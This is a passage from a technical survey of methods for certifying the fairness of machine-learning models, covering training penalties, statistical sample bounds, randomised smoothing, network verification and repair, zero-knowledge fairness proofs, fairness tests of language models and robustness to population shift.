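The method joins two copies of the network side by side into a "product network", which takes a pair of people and outputs the gap between their scores. An existing verifier can then handle each pair as a single input. During training, CertiFair uses the product network to compute an upper bound on this gap and adds the bound to the loss. After training, CertiFair uses it again to look for pairs that violate the fairness rule.

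As printed, the bound used in training leaves out the condition that the two people being compared are similar. It covers the largest gap between any two people's scores, so lowering it also discourages differences that the outcomes justify. The paper proves that the network is fair if this bound reaches zero, but that requires giving everyone the same score, so only the verifier can guarantee that a useful network is fair.

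The verifier checks each combination of categorical features, such as occupation and marital status, separately. It either proves that no similar pair in that combination gets different decisions or finds such a pair. The paper reports the share of combinations with no violation, which is not a share of people, since some combinations are common and others may describe nobody. Here are the results for the narrower definition:

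| | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: CertiFair | Fair combinations: ordinary | Fair combinations: CertiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| German credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| Florida defendants | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

Accuracy fell by about three percentage points or less. The census network still gave a positive prediction to 18.1% of people, compared with 20.8% after ordinary training, so it did not become fair by rejecting everyone. CertiFair also has a local penalty, which covers only people near the training data. It did better than the global penalty on the law-school data, with 86.5% of combinations fair and an accuracy of 86.7%.

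Training took less than 20 minutes in the slowest case. Verification may be the bottleneck, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of categorical features.

The broader definition is stricter than it looks because small differences add up. Suppose two people are similar if their ages differ by up to 5% of the full range. Twenty such steps lead from the youngest possible applicant to the oldest, and each step must leave the decision unchanged. The same applies to every other numerical feature that may vary, so in a combination that passes the check, the network gives everyone the same decision, whatever their age or working hours. On the census data, all combinations passed and accuracy was still 82.3%, which suggests that categories alone predict income fairly well. On the law-school data, only 51.9% of combinations passed, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.9%,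 and the share of positive predictions fell from 21.5% to 9.1%.

### Starting from a fair network

Zhang and Sun start from a provably fair network, one whose decisions never change when a person's sensitive feature does. They try to keep it fair during training without adding a fairness term to the loss.

The starting network has tiny random weights, for example about 0.00005. Zhang and Sun check it with Fairify, a tool introduced in *Fairify Fairness Verification of Neural Networks*. Fairify splits the possible inputs into parts, removes the units that are always inactive in each part, and analyses the smaller networks that remain. It proved all six starting networks fair, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. The one for census income was 75.4% accurate, but about three-quarters of the people in that data have low incomes, so it was probably predicting a low income for everyone, which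 would make it fair but not useful.

To keep the network fair, Zhang and Sun use randomised response, a technique that survey researchers developed to protect privacy. Each time the training program uses a person's record, it keeps the recorded gender with a certain probability and otherwise replaces it with another value. If there are two values and the probability is one half, the network receives a random value that cannot help it predict anything. The method looks for a probability at which the effects of the different values on the weights cancel on average.

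Zhang and Sun's main theorem shows only that the network is "expected to be" fair after a step, although they present the result as a guarantee for every possible input. Changes that average zero in expectation can still move the weights. Suppose the coin flip for each person pushes the weight on gender up or down by one unit. In a batch of 64 people, the size they use, the average push is typically about an eighth of a unit away from zero, so the weight on gender drifts, and someone close to the cut-off could get a different decision if their gender changed. Zhang and Sun show that larger samples make big deviations less likely, but this does not prove that the finished network is fair. Running a verifier on that network could prove it, though they regard this as unnecessary.

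They did test the finished networks by changing the sensitive feature of each person in the test data. The table gives the share of people whose decision stayed the same, along with accuracy, for three of the nine comparisons:

| | Census, gender: same decision | Accuracy | Florida defendants, race: same decision | Accuracy | Law school, gender: same decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
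| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 72.5% | 25.6% | 84.4% |
| Benussi and colleagues | 94.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% | 75.7% |
| U-DIF | 99.7% | 83.2% | 100% | 55.4% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Zhang and Sun | 100% | 83.2% | 100% | 67.8% | 100% | 84.4% |

Zhang and Sun's networks had perfect consistency in all nine comparisons and were usually about as accurate as ordinary ones. Training on the census data took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training. Checking the starting network took another 38 minutes.

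U-DIF's perfect score on the defendants is less impressive than it looks, because its accuracy is about the same as the untrained starting network's, 55.6%, so it may have given nearly everyone the same decision. On the law-school data, changing gender changed the U-DIF network's decision for almost 10% of people. A limit on average score gaps allows this, since a tiny gap can move someone across a cut-off. One would also expect this result if the box used in training held gender fixed.

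The comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, which is to remove gender before training. A network trained this way satisfies Zhang and Sun's definition for every possible input, without a verifier or randomisation. In principle, it need not be less accurate than any other network that satisfies the definition, because such a network's decisions depend only on the other features. The same is true of CertiFair's narrower definition. CertiFair's broader definition and the fair distances that Wicker and colleagues use require more, because they also compare people whose other features differ.

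## Guarantees for a model that is already trained

Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss guarantees nothing by itself, however heavily it is weighted, unlike removing gender from a model's inputs. Training stops at a compromise between accuracy and fairness, and the final penalty may understate the model's unfairness because the search missed the worst cases or because a small batch happened to contain people who faced small gaps. To guarantee anything about the finished model's fairness, a developer has to fix its weights and any cut-off that turns scores into decisions, then bound its unfairness.

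The bound's coverage depends on what the developer assumes. If they assume only that the fair distance is right and the calculation is sound, the bound covers the people in the calculation. Wicker and colleagues aim for this kind of certificate for 1,000 census respondents and every population within the shift budget of those 1,000. They start from a sample because nobody knows the full distribution it came from. But a lender's next applicants will be other people, and these two assumptions alone don't guarantee that the bound covers them.

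### From a sample to the population

Suppose the developer draws n people at random from the population and computes a bound between 0 and 1 on each person's local unfairness. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the probability that the sample average differs from the population average by more than t is at most

2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2t²). Keeping the error to at most 0.05 therefore requires a sample of 738 people, and keeping it to at most 0.01 requires 18,445. Neither number depends on the size of the population or the network.

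Similar reasoning gives a lower bound on the share of the population to which a model is locally fair. Suppose a verifier such as *NNV3* proves the model locally fair to every one of 1,000 people drawn at random from the population. We can then be 95% confident that the model is locally fair to at least 99.7% of the population, because if the share were lower, the chance of all 1,000 people passing would be less than 5%.

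The inequality holds only if the model does not depend on the sample. A model trained on these 738 people could be fair to them but not to anyone else. Using the sample to choose between models also creates dependence. Suppose a developer measures 20 models on the same people and keeps the one that looks fairest. If each measurement has a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.05, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is off by that much. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a dishonest developer who knows the audit data in advance can produce a model that is over 99% accurate on those data and less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same distribution.

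Wicker and colleagues propose bounding the difference between sample and population with Chernoff's inequality, a close relative of Hoeffding's. Both inequalities concern averages of independent quantities, which fits a shift budget of zero. With a positive budget, the people in the sample share it, so how far Ana may move depends on who else is in the sample. The dual bound removes this dependence because, with a fixed penalty λ per unit of movement, it is λγ plus an average in which each person's term depends on nobody else. If scores are probabilities, each term lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee fails only if the sample average is too low, so a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is enough. For an error of t, it needs n = ln(20)/(2t²) people, which is 600 when t = 0.05.

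The developer must also choose λ without looking at the sample. The λ with the lowest total on the sample gets that total partly by chance, so the total is on average too low. The developer can choose λ on the training data, or list 20 candidates beforehand and allow for an error in any of them, which raises the number of people required from 600 to 1,199. A poor choice of λ may raise the bound only slightly. For the four applicants on a line, with a budget of 0.1, a λ of 1 is nearly twice the best value but raises the bound only from 0.327 to 0.350.

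With 1,000 people, the one-sided error is 0.039. The lowest figure that Wicker and colleagues report in their main comparison is 0.042. If a dual bound with λ fixed beforehand came to that figure, it would support only the claim that the population value is at most about 0.081.

### Checking on the training data

Yurochkin and Sun prove a theorem that removes the need for a fresh sample. It bounds the error for every model in a family at once, for example all networks of a given shape, so it also covers whichever one training selects. Statisticians call this uniform convergence. With 95% confidence, the worst average gap on the training data differs from that in the population by at most

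48 · (J + DₓDᵧ/δ)/√n + Dᵧ · √(ln(40)/(2n)).

Dₓ is the largest fair distance between any two people, Dᵧ is the largest possible gap between two scores, and δ is the limit on the average distance to the comparison partners. J measures how varied the family of models is. The last term is Hoeffding's error for a single fixed model, which is 0.043 for 1,000 people, and the terms before it are the additional error from covering the whole family.

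With Dₓ = Dᵧ = 1, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 people, the term 48DₓDᵧ/(δ√n) is about 15, although the gap being bounded cannot exceed 1. Reducing this term to 0.05 takes about 92 million people, and J must still be added to it.

| Quantity bounded to within 0.05, with 95% confidence | People needed | Can they be the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Average local unfairness of one model | 738 | No |
| Dual bound, λ fixed beforehand (one-sided) | 600 | No |
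| Dual bound, best of 20 listed values of λ (one-sided) | 1,199 | No |
| Yurochkin and Sun's measure, for every model in a family | More than 92 million | Yes |

Yurochkin and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for the worst-case loss that SenSR minimises, also assuming that the loss changes by at most K per unit of fair distance. The corresponding term is 48KD²/√(nγ), where D is the largest fair distance and γ limits the average squared movement. With K = D = 1, γ = 0.01 and n = 1,000 people, this term is also about 15.

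SenSR also provably finds a fair model if the model family contains one that is both fair and accurate. More precisely, if some model has a worst-case loss of at most c in the population, the model that minimises the worst-case training loss has a worst-case loss that exceeds its ordinary loss by at most c + 2e, where e is the error from the theorem. This holds only if training reaches the true minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

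Constants like 48 come from the method of proof, and the real errors are probably far smaller. The theorems establish that the error disappears as the data grow, which is a good reason to think that training against the worst case is sound in principle, but they cannot certify a particular model on a data set of ordinary size. A developer who wants a numerical guarantee does better to hold back 738 people from training and test the model on them.

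### Testing for unfairness

An auditor can instead look for unfairness too large to be a result of chance. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, propose a test with four steps:

1. Start at the features of each person in the audit data and climb the slope of loss − λ · (fair distance)² for a fixed number of steps.
2. Divide the loss at the end point by the loss at the start.
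3. Average these ratios and subtract 1.645 standard errors.
4. Call the model unfair if the result is above 1.25.

The threshold adapts the 80% rule for approval rates, so a person's loss may grow to at most 1.25 times its original value. The model must be independent of the audit data, as with Hoeffding's inequality.

Maity and colleagues test the average ratio that this search produces rather than the true worst case, so the statistics are valid even though the search may miss the worst similar person. In large samples, a model whose average ratio is at most 1.25 has at most a 5% chance of failing the test. The chance that an unfair model passes has no such limit. Suppose the ratios average 1.30 with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 1,000 people, the lower confidence bound on the average is 1.24 and the model passes, but with 4,000 people the bound is 1.27 and it fails.

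Maity and colleagues ran the test on models that predict income from census data, ten times for each training method. None of the models received race or gender as an input. "Reductions" is a group-fairness method:

| | Balanced accuracy | Average test result | Called unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Projection | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Reductions | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
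| SenSR | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

Reductions almost eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women but had the worst result for individuals. SenSR did well, which is less surprising because it trains against nearly the same search that the test uses, with a fair distance learned in the same way.

The ratio of losses is an odd measure of unfair treatment. With the usual logarithmic loss, a ratio of 1.25 corresponds to a fall in the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.42, or from 0.99 to 0.9875. A tiny change in a confident prediction can therefore raise the ratio more than a large change in an uncertain one. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that very small losses make the ratios more variable and the test weaker.

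The test also depends on the fair distance. In a simulation, Maity and colleagues rotated the ignored direction by 5 or 10 degrees, and the test rejected some models that were fair under the correct distance. Their bound on the effect of such errors grows exponentially with the length of the search, but a short search lets unfair models pass. They ran 500 steps on the census data and recommend searching for as long as the computing budget allows. The search needs access to the model's gradients, so the test mainly suits a company's own investigators.

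### Adding noise to a finished model

Randomised smoothing can make any trained classifier fair by changing how people use it. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, add random noise to an applicant's features many times, run the model each time, and use the share of approvals as the applicant's score.

The case of a single feature shows why this works. Let the noise follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whose peak height is 1/(σ√(2π)). Moving an applicant by a distance a shifts the curve by a. If the model approves everyone above a cut-off, the share of approvals changes by the area under a stretch of the curve of length a, which is at most a/(σ√(2π)). Yeom and Fredrikson prove that no other model can exceed this bound. Setting σ = 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, therefore keeps the gap between any two people's scores within the distance between them. For a Mahalanobis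 distance whose matrix has inverse S, noise with covariance S/(2π) has the same effect.

The result is the original inequality of Dwork and colleagues, with L = 1, for every possible pair of people. Everyone's local unfairness is at most δ, so the average is too, in every population and for any shift budget. No other guarantee in this section covers as much with as few assumptions about the model. Doubling the noise halves the permitted gap. A feature that the distance ignores would need infinite noise, so the developer has to remove it instead.

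In practice, the developer can only estimate the share of approvals. Yeom and Fredrikson drew 100,000 noisy copies of each person. With that many copies, the gap between the estimates for any given pair stays within the fair distance plus 0.01, except with a probability of about 0.0002.

The experiments covered smoothed neural networks for four tasks. Before smoothing, three of the networks were within 1.5 percentage points of a logistic regression's accuracy. On the fourth task, detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings, the network reached 96.6% and the regression 82.2%. With two of the three types of distance tested, smoothing lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

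Two aspects of the experiment make these results look better than they are. The accuracies were measured after turning scores back into yes-or-no decisions, which no longer have the guarantee because scores of 0.501 and 0.499 lead to opposite decisions. The weights in the distance also came from the logistic regression, so the features that best predict the outcome received the least noise. A distance that gives little weight to a predictive feature, such as working hours, would require more noise in that feature and probably reduce accuracy more.

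Yeom and Fredrikson also suggest working backwards from a finished model to the distance under which it is fair. For a linear score with weights of 0.3 on income and −0.1 on gender, the smallest such distance is 0.3 times the difference in income plus 0.1 times the difference in gender. Someone who believes gender should not count can reject the model on that basis, without proposing a complete distance of their own.

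Weighted features don't work for photographs, where a change of skin tone alters thousands of pixels. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model, which converts a photo into a list of numbers and back. Changing the numbers in one direction makes the skin paler, and all versions of a face within a set limit along that direction count as similar. One round of smoothing finds a ball that contains the network's internal summaries of all these versions. A second round finds how far a summary can move before the decision might change. If that distance is greater than the ball's radius, then with high probability every version gets the same decision.

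Peychev and colleagues tested their method on models that predict whether a celebrity is smiling. After ordinary training, they could certify 0.6% of faces against changes in skin tone. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised this to 12.2%, and their method raised it to 98.0%. Accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 86.3%. When skin tone, age and hair colour could all vary, the certified shares were 0%, 3.6% and 86.5%, respectively. Each certificate took up to six seconds, so they tested only 312 faces. For that sample size, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of 7.7 percentage points.

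The certificates depend heavily on the generative model. Computing the direction for pale skin in another way and using a different limit on movement raised the share certified with synthetic images from 12.2% to 90.3%. Peychev and colleagues warn that the model may leave out faces that a human would call similar, and the certificate does not cover any faces left out.

### Searching and repairing finished networks

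Smoothing replaces the model's scores, but a developer who wants to keep the original network can instead search it systematically for violations. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a tool that looks for two people who differ only in protected features but get different decisions. Concolic testing runs a program on an actual input, records the condition behind each branch the program takes, and uses a solver to find an input that takes another branch. In a neural network, each ReLU unit is a branch, because it passes a positive input through unchanged and otherwise outputs zero.

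PyFair joins two copies of the network, which share the unprotected features but receive separate values for the protected ones. If the tool explores every branch without finding a case where the two copies reach different decisions, and its encoding of the network is exact, the network is fair in this sense for every permitted input. If the tool runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

The tool found violations in many benchmark networks, including some for which Fairify had reported none under the settings used. It also found violations in networks that developers had already retrained to reduce bias, further evidence that training alone does not guarantee fairness. Proofs of fairness are harder to obtain. Two copies of a network with 50 ReLU units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of branches, and Huang and colleagues report that both the number of paths and the computation needed to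 solve them limit complete verification. Better solvers may help. Vidal and Ferry report that advances in algorithms and hardware have made the best solvers for mixed-integer linear programmes between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* presents ProF, a method for removing violations a developer has already found, without full retraining. ProF starts from a repair set of people whose decision changes when their protected features change. It first adjusts the network's earlier layers to narrow the range of internal values across each person's set of similar people. It then solves a mixed-integer programme for new last-layer weights that give everyone in each of these sets the same decision.

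The paper's two-unit network, used earlier as an example of loose interval bounds, also shows how a repair works. Its output is 1 − 0.1 × (h₁ + h₂), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), and outputs of zero or more mean approval. The protected feature x₁ can be anything from 0 to 8, and x₂ can be between −1 and 1. A person at (4, 0) has an output of 0.2, but a similar person at (8, 1) has −0.6, the lowest output possible. Raising the constant from 1 to 1.6 is enough to approve everyone. Interval bounds put the lowest output at −1.8, so a repair based on them would raise the constant by 1.8 instead of 0.6. ProF uses tighter symbolic bounds in the last layer to avoid such excessive changes.

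The proof covers only the people in the repair set and those similar to them. For everyone else, the paper offers only measurements. ProF reduced unfairness by an average of 95.93% on the full data sets and 93.16% over the full range of inputs, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. The abstract gives ProF's two figures as maximums rather than averages. If 10% of applicants had faced discrimination before the repair, a 96% reduction would lower that share to 0.4%.

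### Certificates that keep the model secret

All these checks require access to the model, which a lender may refuse to give. Ana would then have to trust the lender's own account of her local unfairness. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) removes this need with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The lender first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model without disclosing the weights. When Ana applies, the lender can send her a fairness certificate for her own case, with a proof that it computed the certificate correctly from the committed model. The system works for fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.

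Cryptography can prove that the lender did the calculation, but not that the result holds for people outside the audit data. Luck and colleagues examined nine proposals for auditing secret models and found six at least partly open to attack. In their attack, the developer follows the training procedure correctly but uses forged data, chosen so that the model behaves well on audit data the developer knows in advance. The proof that the model passed the audit is still valid. To prevent this attack, the audit data must be independent of the model and its training data, which Hoeffding's inequality also requires. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they use public test data or reuse data the developer has seen.

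This attack does not work on FairProof because FairProof checks the people who apply instead of a fixed audit set. For the same reason, it guarantees nothing before the lender starts using the model. Ana's certificate also does not help an applicant who differs from her.

Model size is becoming less of an obstacle to proving fairness. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, produced a zero-knowledge proof of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. *FairZK* derives new fairness bounds for logistic regression and neural networks from quantities such as the most that a layer can stretch its inputs. The proof shows that the bound is correct, but the bound may still be loose.

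### Language models

A language model that screens job applicants is much harder to certify. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the model in the *FairZK* experiment. A language model also takes text as input, and there is no agreed fair distance between texts. It can also give different answers to the same question. Smoothing requires only the model's answers, so it could apply in principle, but the developer would need a suitable kind of noise for text and perhaps 100,000 answers per applicant.

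Researchers commonly test a language model's fairness by comparing its answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAFFE, a framework that automates this comparison. The tester specifies the purpose of the prompt, the preceding conversation and the minimum acceptable similarity between answers. CAFFE generates the prompts and measures how close the answers are in meaning. On models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families, it improved detection of fairness violations by up to 60% over an earlier testing method. The earlier tests evidently missed many violations, so a clean result from any one set of prompts is weak evidence that a model is fair.

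Some differences between groups do not show up in a model's decisions. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice with 30 prompts, each in eight versions that varied the user's age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 used significantly more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, and Llama's tone varied more widely between groups. The study is small, with one answer per version, and counting words cannot show whether the advice was worse.

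Paired prompts can support a statistical guarantee if they are a random sample from a clearly defined set. In the hiring test by Gao, Jiang and Yan, the answer changed with the name in 7.4% of 24,024 pairs. If those pairs were independent random draws, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true share between 6.5% and 8.3%. That range would apply only to that kind of profile and that version of the model, and it would not show which applicants are affected.

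Developers can also instruct a language model to be fair. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B pairs of similar medical exam questions, with a prompt that described the inequality of Dwork and colleagues and told the model to give similar answers similar scores. Accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, perhaps partly because each question offered clues to the other. They report only accuracy, not whether the scores satisfied the inequality, and such an instruction does not guarantee that the scores will satisfy it.

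## Choosing how much population shift to cover

A certificate of distributional individual fairness applies only to populations within the shift budget γ of the observed one, so it guarantees nothing about next year's applicants if they differ from this year's by more than γ. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) states the same condition for decision rules designed to withstand shifts, whose protection holds whenever the true test population lies inside the chosen set. A larger budget makes it more likely that the true population is covered, but it also raises the bound. A bound of 1 on the gap between two probabilities is uninformative because every model satisfies it.

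For the four applicants on a line, whose score rises between 2.4 and 2.6, the worst average gap grows with the budget like this:

| Shift budget γ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst average gap | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.327 | 0.382 | 0.600 |

At a budget of 0.85, all the applicants can move to where the gap is 0.6, so the distributional value equals the global one. With a tolerance of 0.35, the score passes at a budget of 0.1 and fails at 0.2, with a break-even budget of about 0.14. A developer who can't settle on a budget could publish the break-even budget and let a regulator judge whether a larger shift is likely.

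For neural networks, the computed bound also gets less accurate as the budget grows. In the small network that Wicker and colleagues tested, the upper bound grew to almost ten times the lower bound as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2. The way the upper bound is constructed can cause this much error by itself. For the one-feature linear score, the upper bound rises from 0.12 to 0.50 over that range, while the true value stays at 0.05.

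### Shifts between states and years

Wicker and colleagues also tested their bounds on real shifts by training networks on census data from California and applying them to other states. They set γ to the upper quartile of the Wasserstein distances between the data for different pairs of states. They report values of 0.15 for the Employment task and 0.4 for Coverage. For each state, they calculated interval bounds on people's local unfairness and compared these with their bounds on distributional unfairness.

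The lower bound closely followed the worst result in any state. The upper bound was higher but reasonably tight, especially for networks trained with the distributional losses. A second test used survey years from 2015 to 2021 instead of states. The shifts were smaller, but the pattern was the same.

The main comparison of training methods includes similar figures. This table gives the average interval bound on local unfairness in the original test data, the highest average in any shifted data set, and the upper bound on distributional unfairness at γ = 0.1:

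| | Employment: original | Employment: worst shift | Employment: upper bound | Coverage: original | Coverage: worst shift | Coverage: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.639 | 0.538 | 0.865 | 0.899 |
| F-IBP | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.178 | 0.162 | 0.253 | 0.288 |
| L-DIF | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.101 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| U-DIF | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.042 | 0.071 |

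Most of the averages rise considerably under real shifts. The upper bound exceeds the worst observed shift in every row, even though γ = 0.1 is only a quarter of the budget that the distances between states suggest for Coverage.

That does not prove that the upper bound is sound. A sound bound has to hold for every population within the budget, and the other states are a small selection that nobody picked for being unfair. If all four applicants on the line move 0.1 to the right, or all move 0.1 to the left, the average gap is still 0.15. A mistaken bound of 0.2 would pass both tests, even though another population at the same distance has an average gap of 0.327.

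The state results are also interval bounds, so the test doesn't compare the certificate with any individual's true unfairness. The close match with the lower bound is hard to interpret, because a lower bound should reflect real score gaps, and interval bounds usually overstate those gaps.

The choice of quartile also leaves gaps, because a quarter of the 1,225 pairs of states are further apart than γ. Only the 49 pairs that include California matter for a model trained there, and in principle all 49 could be in that quarter, which would put every other state outside the budget.

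A developer who has data from another state can bound local unfairness there directly, without choosing the budget γ. Developers need the budget for populations that nobody has surveyed yet.

### Estimating γ for an unknown future

Wicker and colleagues say that in practice the estimate would come from domain knowledge. Past changes are an obvious starting point. For example, seven annual surveys give six year-to-year changes. If the next change is equally likely to rank anywhere among all seven changes, it has a one-in-seven chance (14%) of being the largest. A recession could easily make that assumption false. Changes can also accumulate, so a model used for three years may need three times the annual budget.

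*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), which deals with electricity trading, suggests trying several budgets on historical data. A lender could do the same by training a model on 2015 data and checking which budgets would have covered the shift in later years. But according to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a budget chosen by rule of thumb is not guaranteed to cover the true population with high probability.

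The set of populations to cover can be centered on a forecast instead of the observed population. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses one model to predict the future population and another to estimate how large a budget the prediction needs. For example, if a lender's applicants are getting steadily older, the budget has to cover only the error in the forecast. In experiments that included shifted data, this could make the sets more reliable, but it did not necessarily lead to smaller budgets or better decisions.

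### Units and the number of features

A value of γ means little without the units of the features. If income is the only feature that changes and its standard deviation is $50,000, γ = 0.1 allows an average change of $5,000 when income is measured in standard deviations, but only $1,000 when it is measured in units of $10,000.

The budget is less intuitive for categorical features. If each occupation has its own 0-or-1 column, switching occupation changes two columns by 1, a straight-line distance of √2, so a budget of 0.1 lets about 7% of people switch. If the developer divides each column by its standard deviation, joining an occupation that 1% of people hold is a move of at least 10 units, so the same budget lets at most 1% of people join it. Publishing a few such examples alongside γ would help.

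The rule for combining changes in several features also matters. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) gives an extreme example from finance, where the allowance for shift is the same for every permitted portfolio if the distance is the largest change in any one asset's return. The allowance then has no effect on which portfolio an investor chooses, though it can have one if the distance is the sum of the changes.

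Estimating distances between populations from samples gets much harder as the number of features grows. *From Fragile to Certified* bounds how large the budget must be for a set centred on a sample to contain the population the sample came from. With d features (at least two) and a limit on the average distance, this budget shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of people in the sample. With ten features, halving the budget takes about a thousand times as many people.

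Distances between states have the same problem. If two random samples of 1,000 people come from a single population with ten independent, normally distributed features, measured in standard deviations, the samples are at least about 1.8 apart, because a typical person's closest match in the other sample is that far away. On average, sampling noise makes populations look further apart than they are, which leads to budgets that are safe but too large. A useful check is to split one state's data in half at random and measure the distance between the halves.

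Developers can avoid part of this problem by using γ only for real shifts and handling sampling error separately. If λ is chosen beforehand, the sampling margin for the dual bound does not depend on the number of features.

### Group fairness under shift

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, bound a model's average loss in nearby populations where each outcome, such as repaying a loan, is equally common in every group. They measure closeness with the Hellinger distance, which compares how common each kind of person is in two populations. It ignores how different the kinds are from each other. If a kind makes up a share p of one population and q of the other, the squared distance is

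1 − the sum of √(pq) over all kinds.

The distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no kind of person in common.

The method divides people into subpopulations by group and outcome. In the simpler setting, which Kang and colleagues call sensitive shifting, only the sizes of the subpopulations change. Finding the worst case is then a convex problem with an exact solution. It requires only each subpopulation's share and average loss. In general shifting, people's other features can change too. The bound for this setting also uses the variance of the losses, and it can be loose. Both calculations treat the model as a black box, so they work for large networks.

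Sometimes no suitable population falls within the budget. In the earlier example with equal numbers of men and women, 80% of the men and 40% of the women repaid. The nearest population with equal repayment rates has a rate of 61% for both groups, and its Hellinger distance from the original is 0.149, so the method cannot give a certificate for a budget below 0.149.

Kang and colleagues tested small networks on six data sets, comparing each bound with the results on 30,000 randomly generated populations. The bounds were usually tight under sensitive shifting and looser under general shifting. On census income data, they also compared an ordinary network with a hypothetical one that has the same error rate in every subpopulation. The table gives the upper bounds on the error rate:

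| Hellinger distance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive shifting, ordinary network | 18.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| Sensitive shifting, equal error rates | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| General shifting, ordinary network | 27.4% | 55.9% | 82.8% |
| General shifting, equal error rates | 26.6% | 55.3% | 82.4% |

The bound separates the two networks well under sensitive shifting but hardly at all under general shifting. At a distance of 0.5, up to 44% of the shifted population can be kinds of people who were absent from the original population, and either network could be wrong about all of them.

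If the error rate is at most ε for every combination of group and outcome, the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds are also at most ε in these populations. A limit on the overall error rate is not enough, because a model with an overall error rate of 10% could be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 10% of the population.

*From Fragile to Certified* instead bounds the gap between groups directly, for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. It uses a Wasserstein budget but holds each person's group and outcome fixed, so only the other features can shift. Its algorithm calculates how far each person is from the model's cut-off, then uses the budget on the decision changes that widen the gap most per unit of budget. For a nonlinear model, it finds the distance to the cut-off by numerical search. If the search misses the nearest point, the bound can be too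 low.

The approval rates of small groups are especially sensitive to population shift. In a sample of 900 people from one group and 100 from another, changing one decision moves the approval rate by 0.11 percentage points in the larger group and by 1 point in the smaller one.

The researchers tested the method on applications for home-equity credit. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew 1,000 people from the data set, trained a model on them and calculated the worst-case gap for a budget of 0.01. The worst-case gap was usually larger than the gap in the full data set. Because the samples all came from that data set, the experiment tests protection against sampling error, not against a move to another state or year. The paper's theorem requires the budget to exceed α/√N, and the formula for the constant α starts with a factor of 48. If α were 48, a budget of 0.01 would require more than 23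 million people.

| | What it bounds | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | Average score gap between similar people | Any feature |
| Kang and colleagues | Average loss when outcomes are equally common in every group | Sizes of groups and outcomes, and other features under general shifting |
| *From Fragile to Certified* | Gap in approval or error rates between groups | Features other than group and outcome |

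Both group methods address problems that individual fairness allows. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 is perfectly fair to individuals, but its high loss would show up in the bound from Kang and colleagues. An individually fair model can also approve two groups at very different rates if the groups are far apart in fair distance, and *From Fragile to Certified* limits the difference in approval rates. Neither method would reliably catch the reversed answers in the hiring test of GPT-5.4-mini, which almost cancelled out between the groups.
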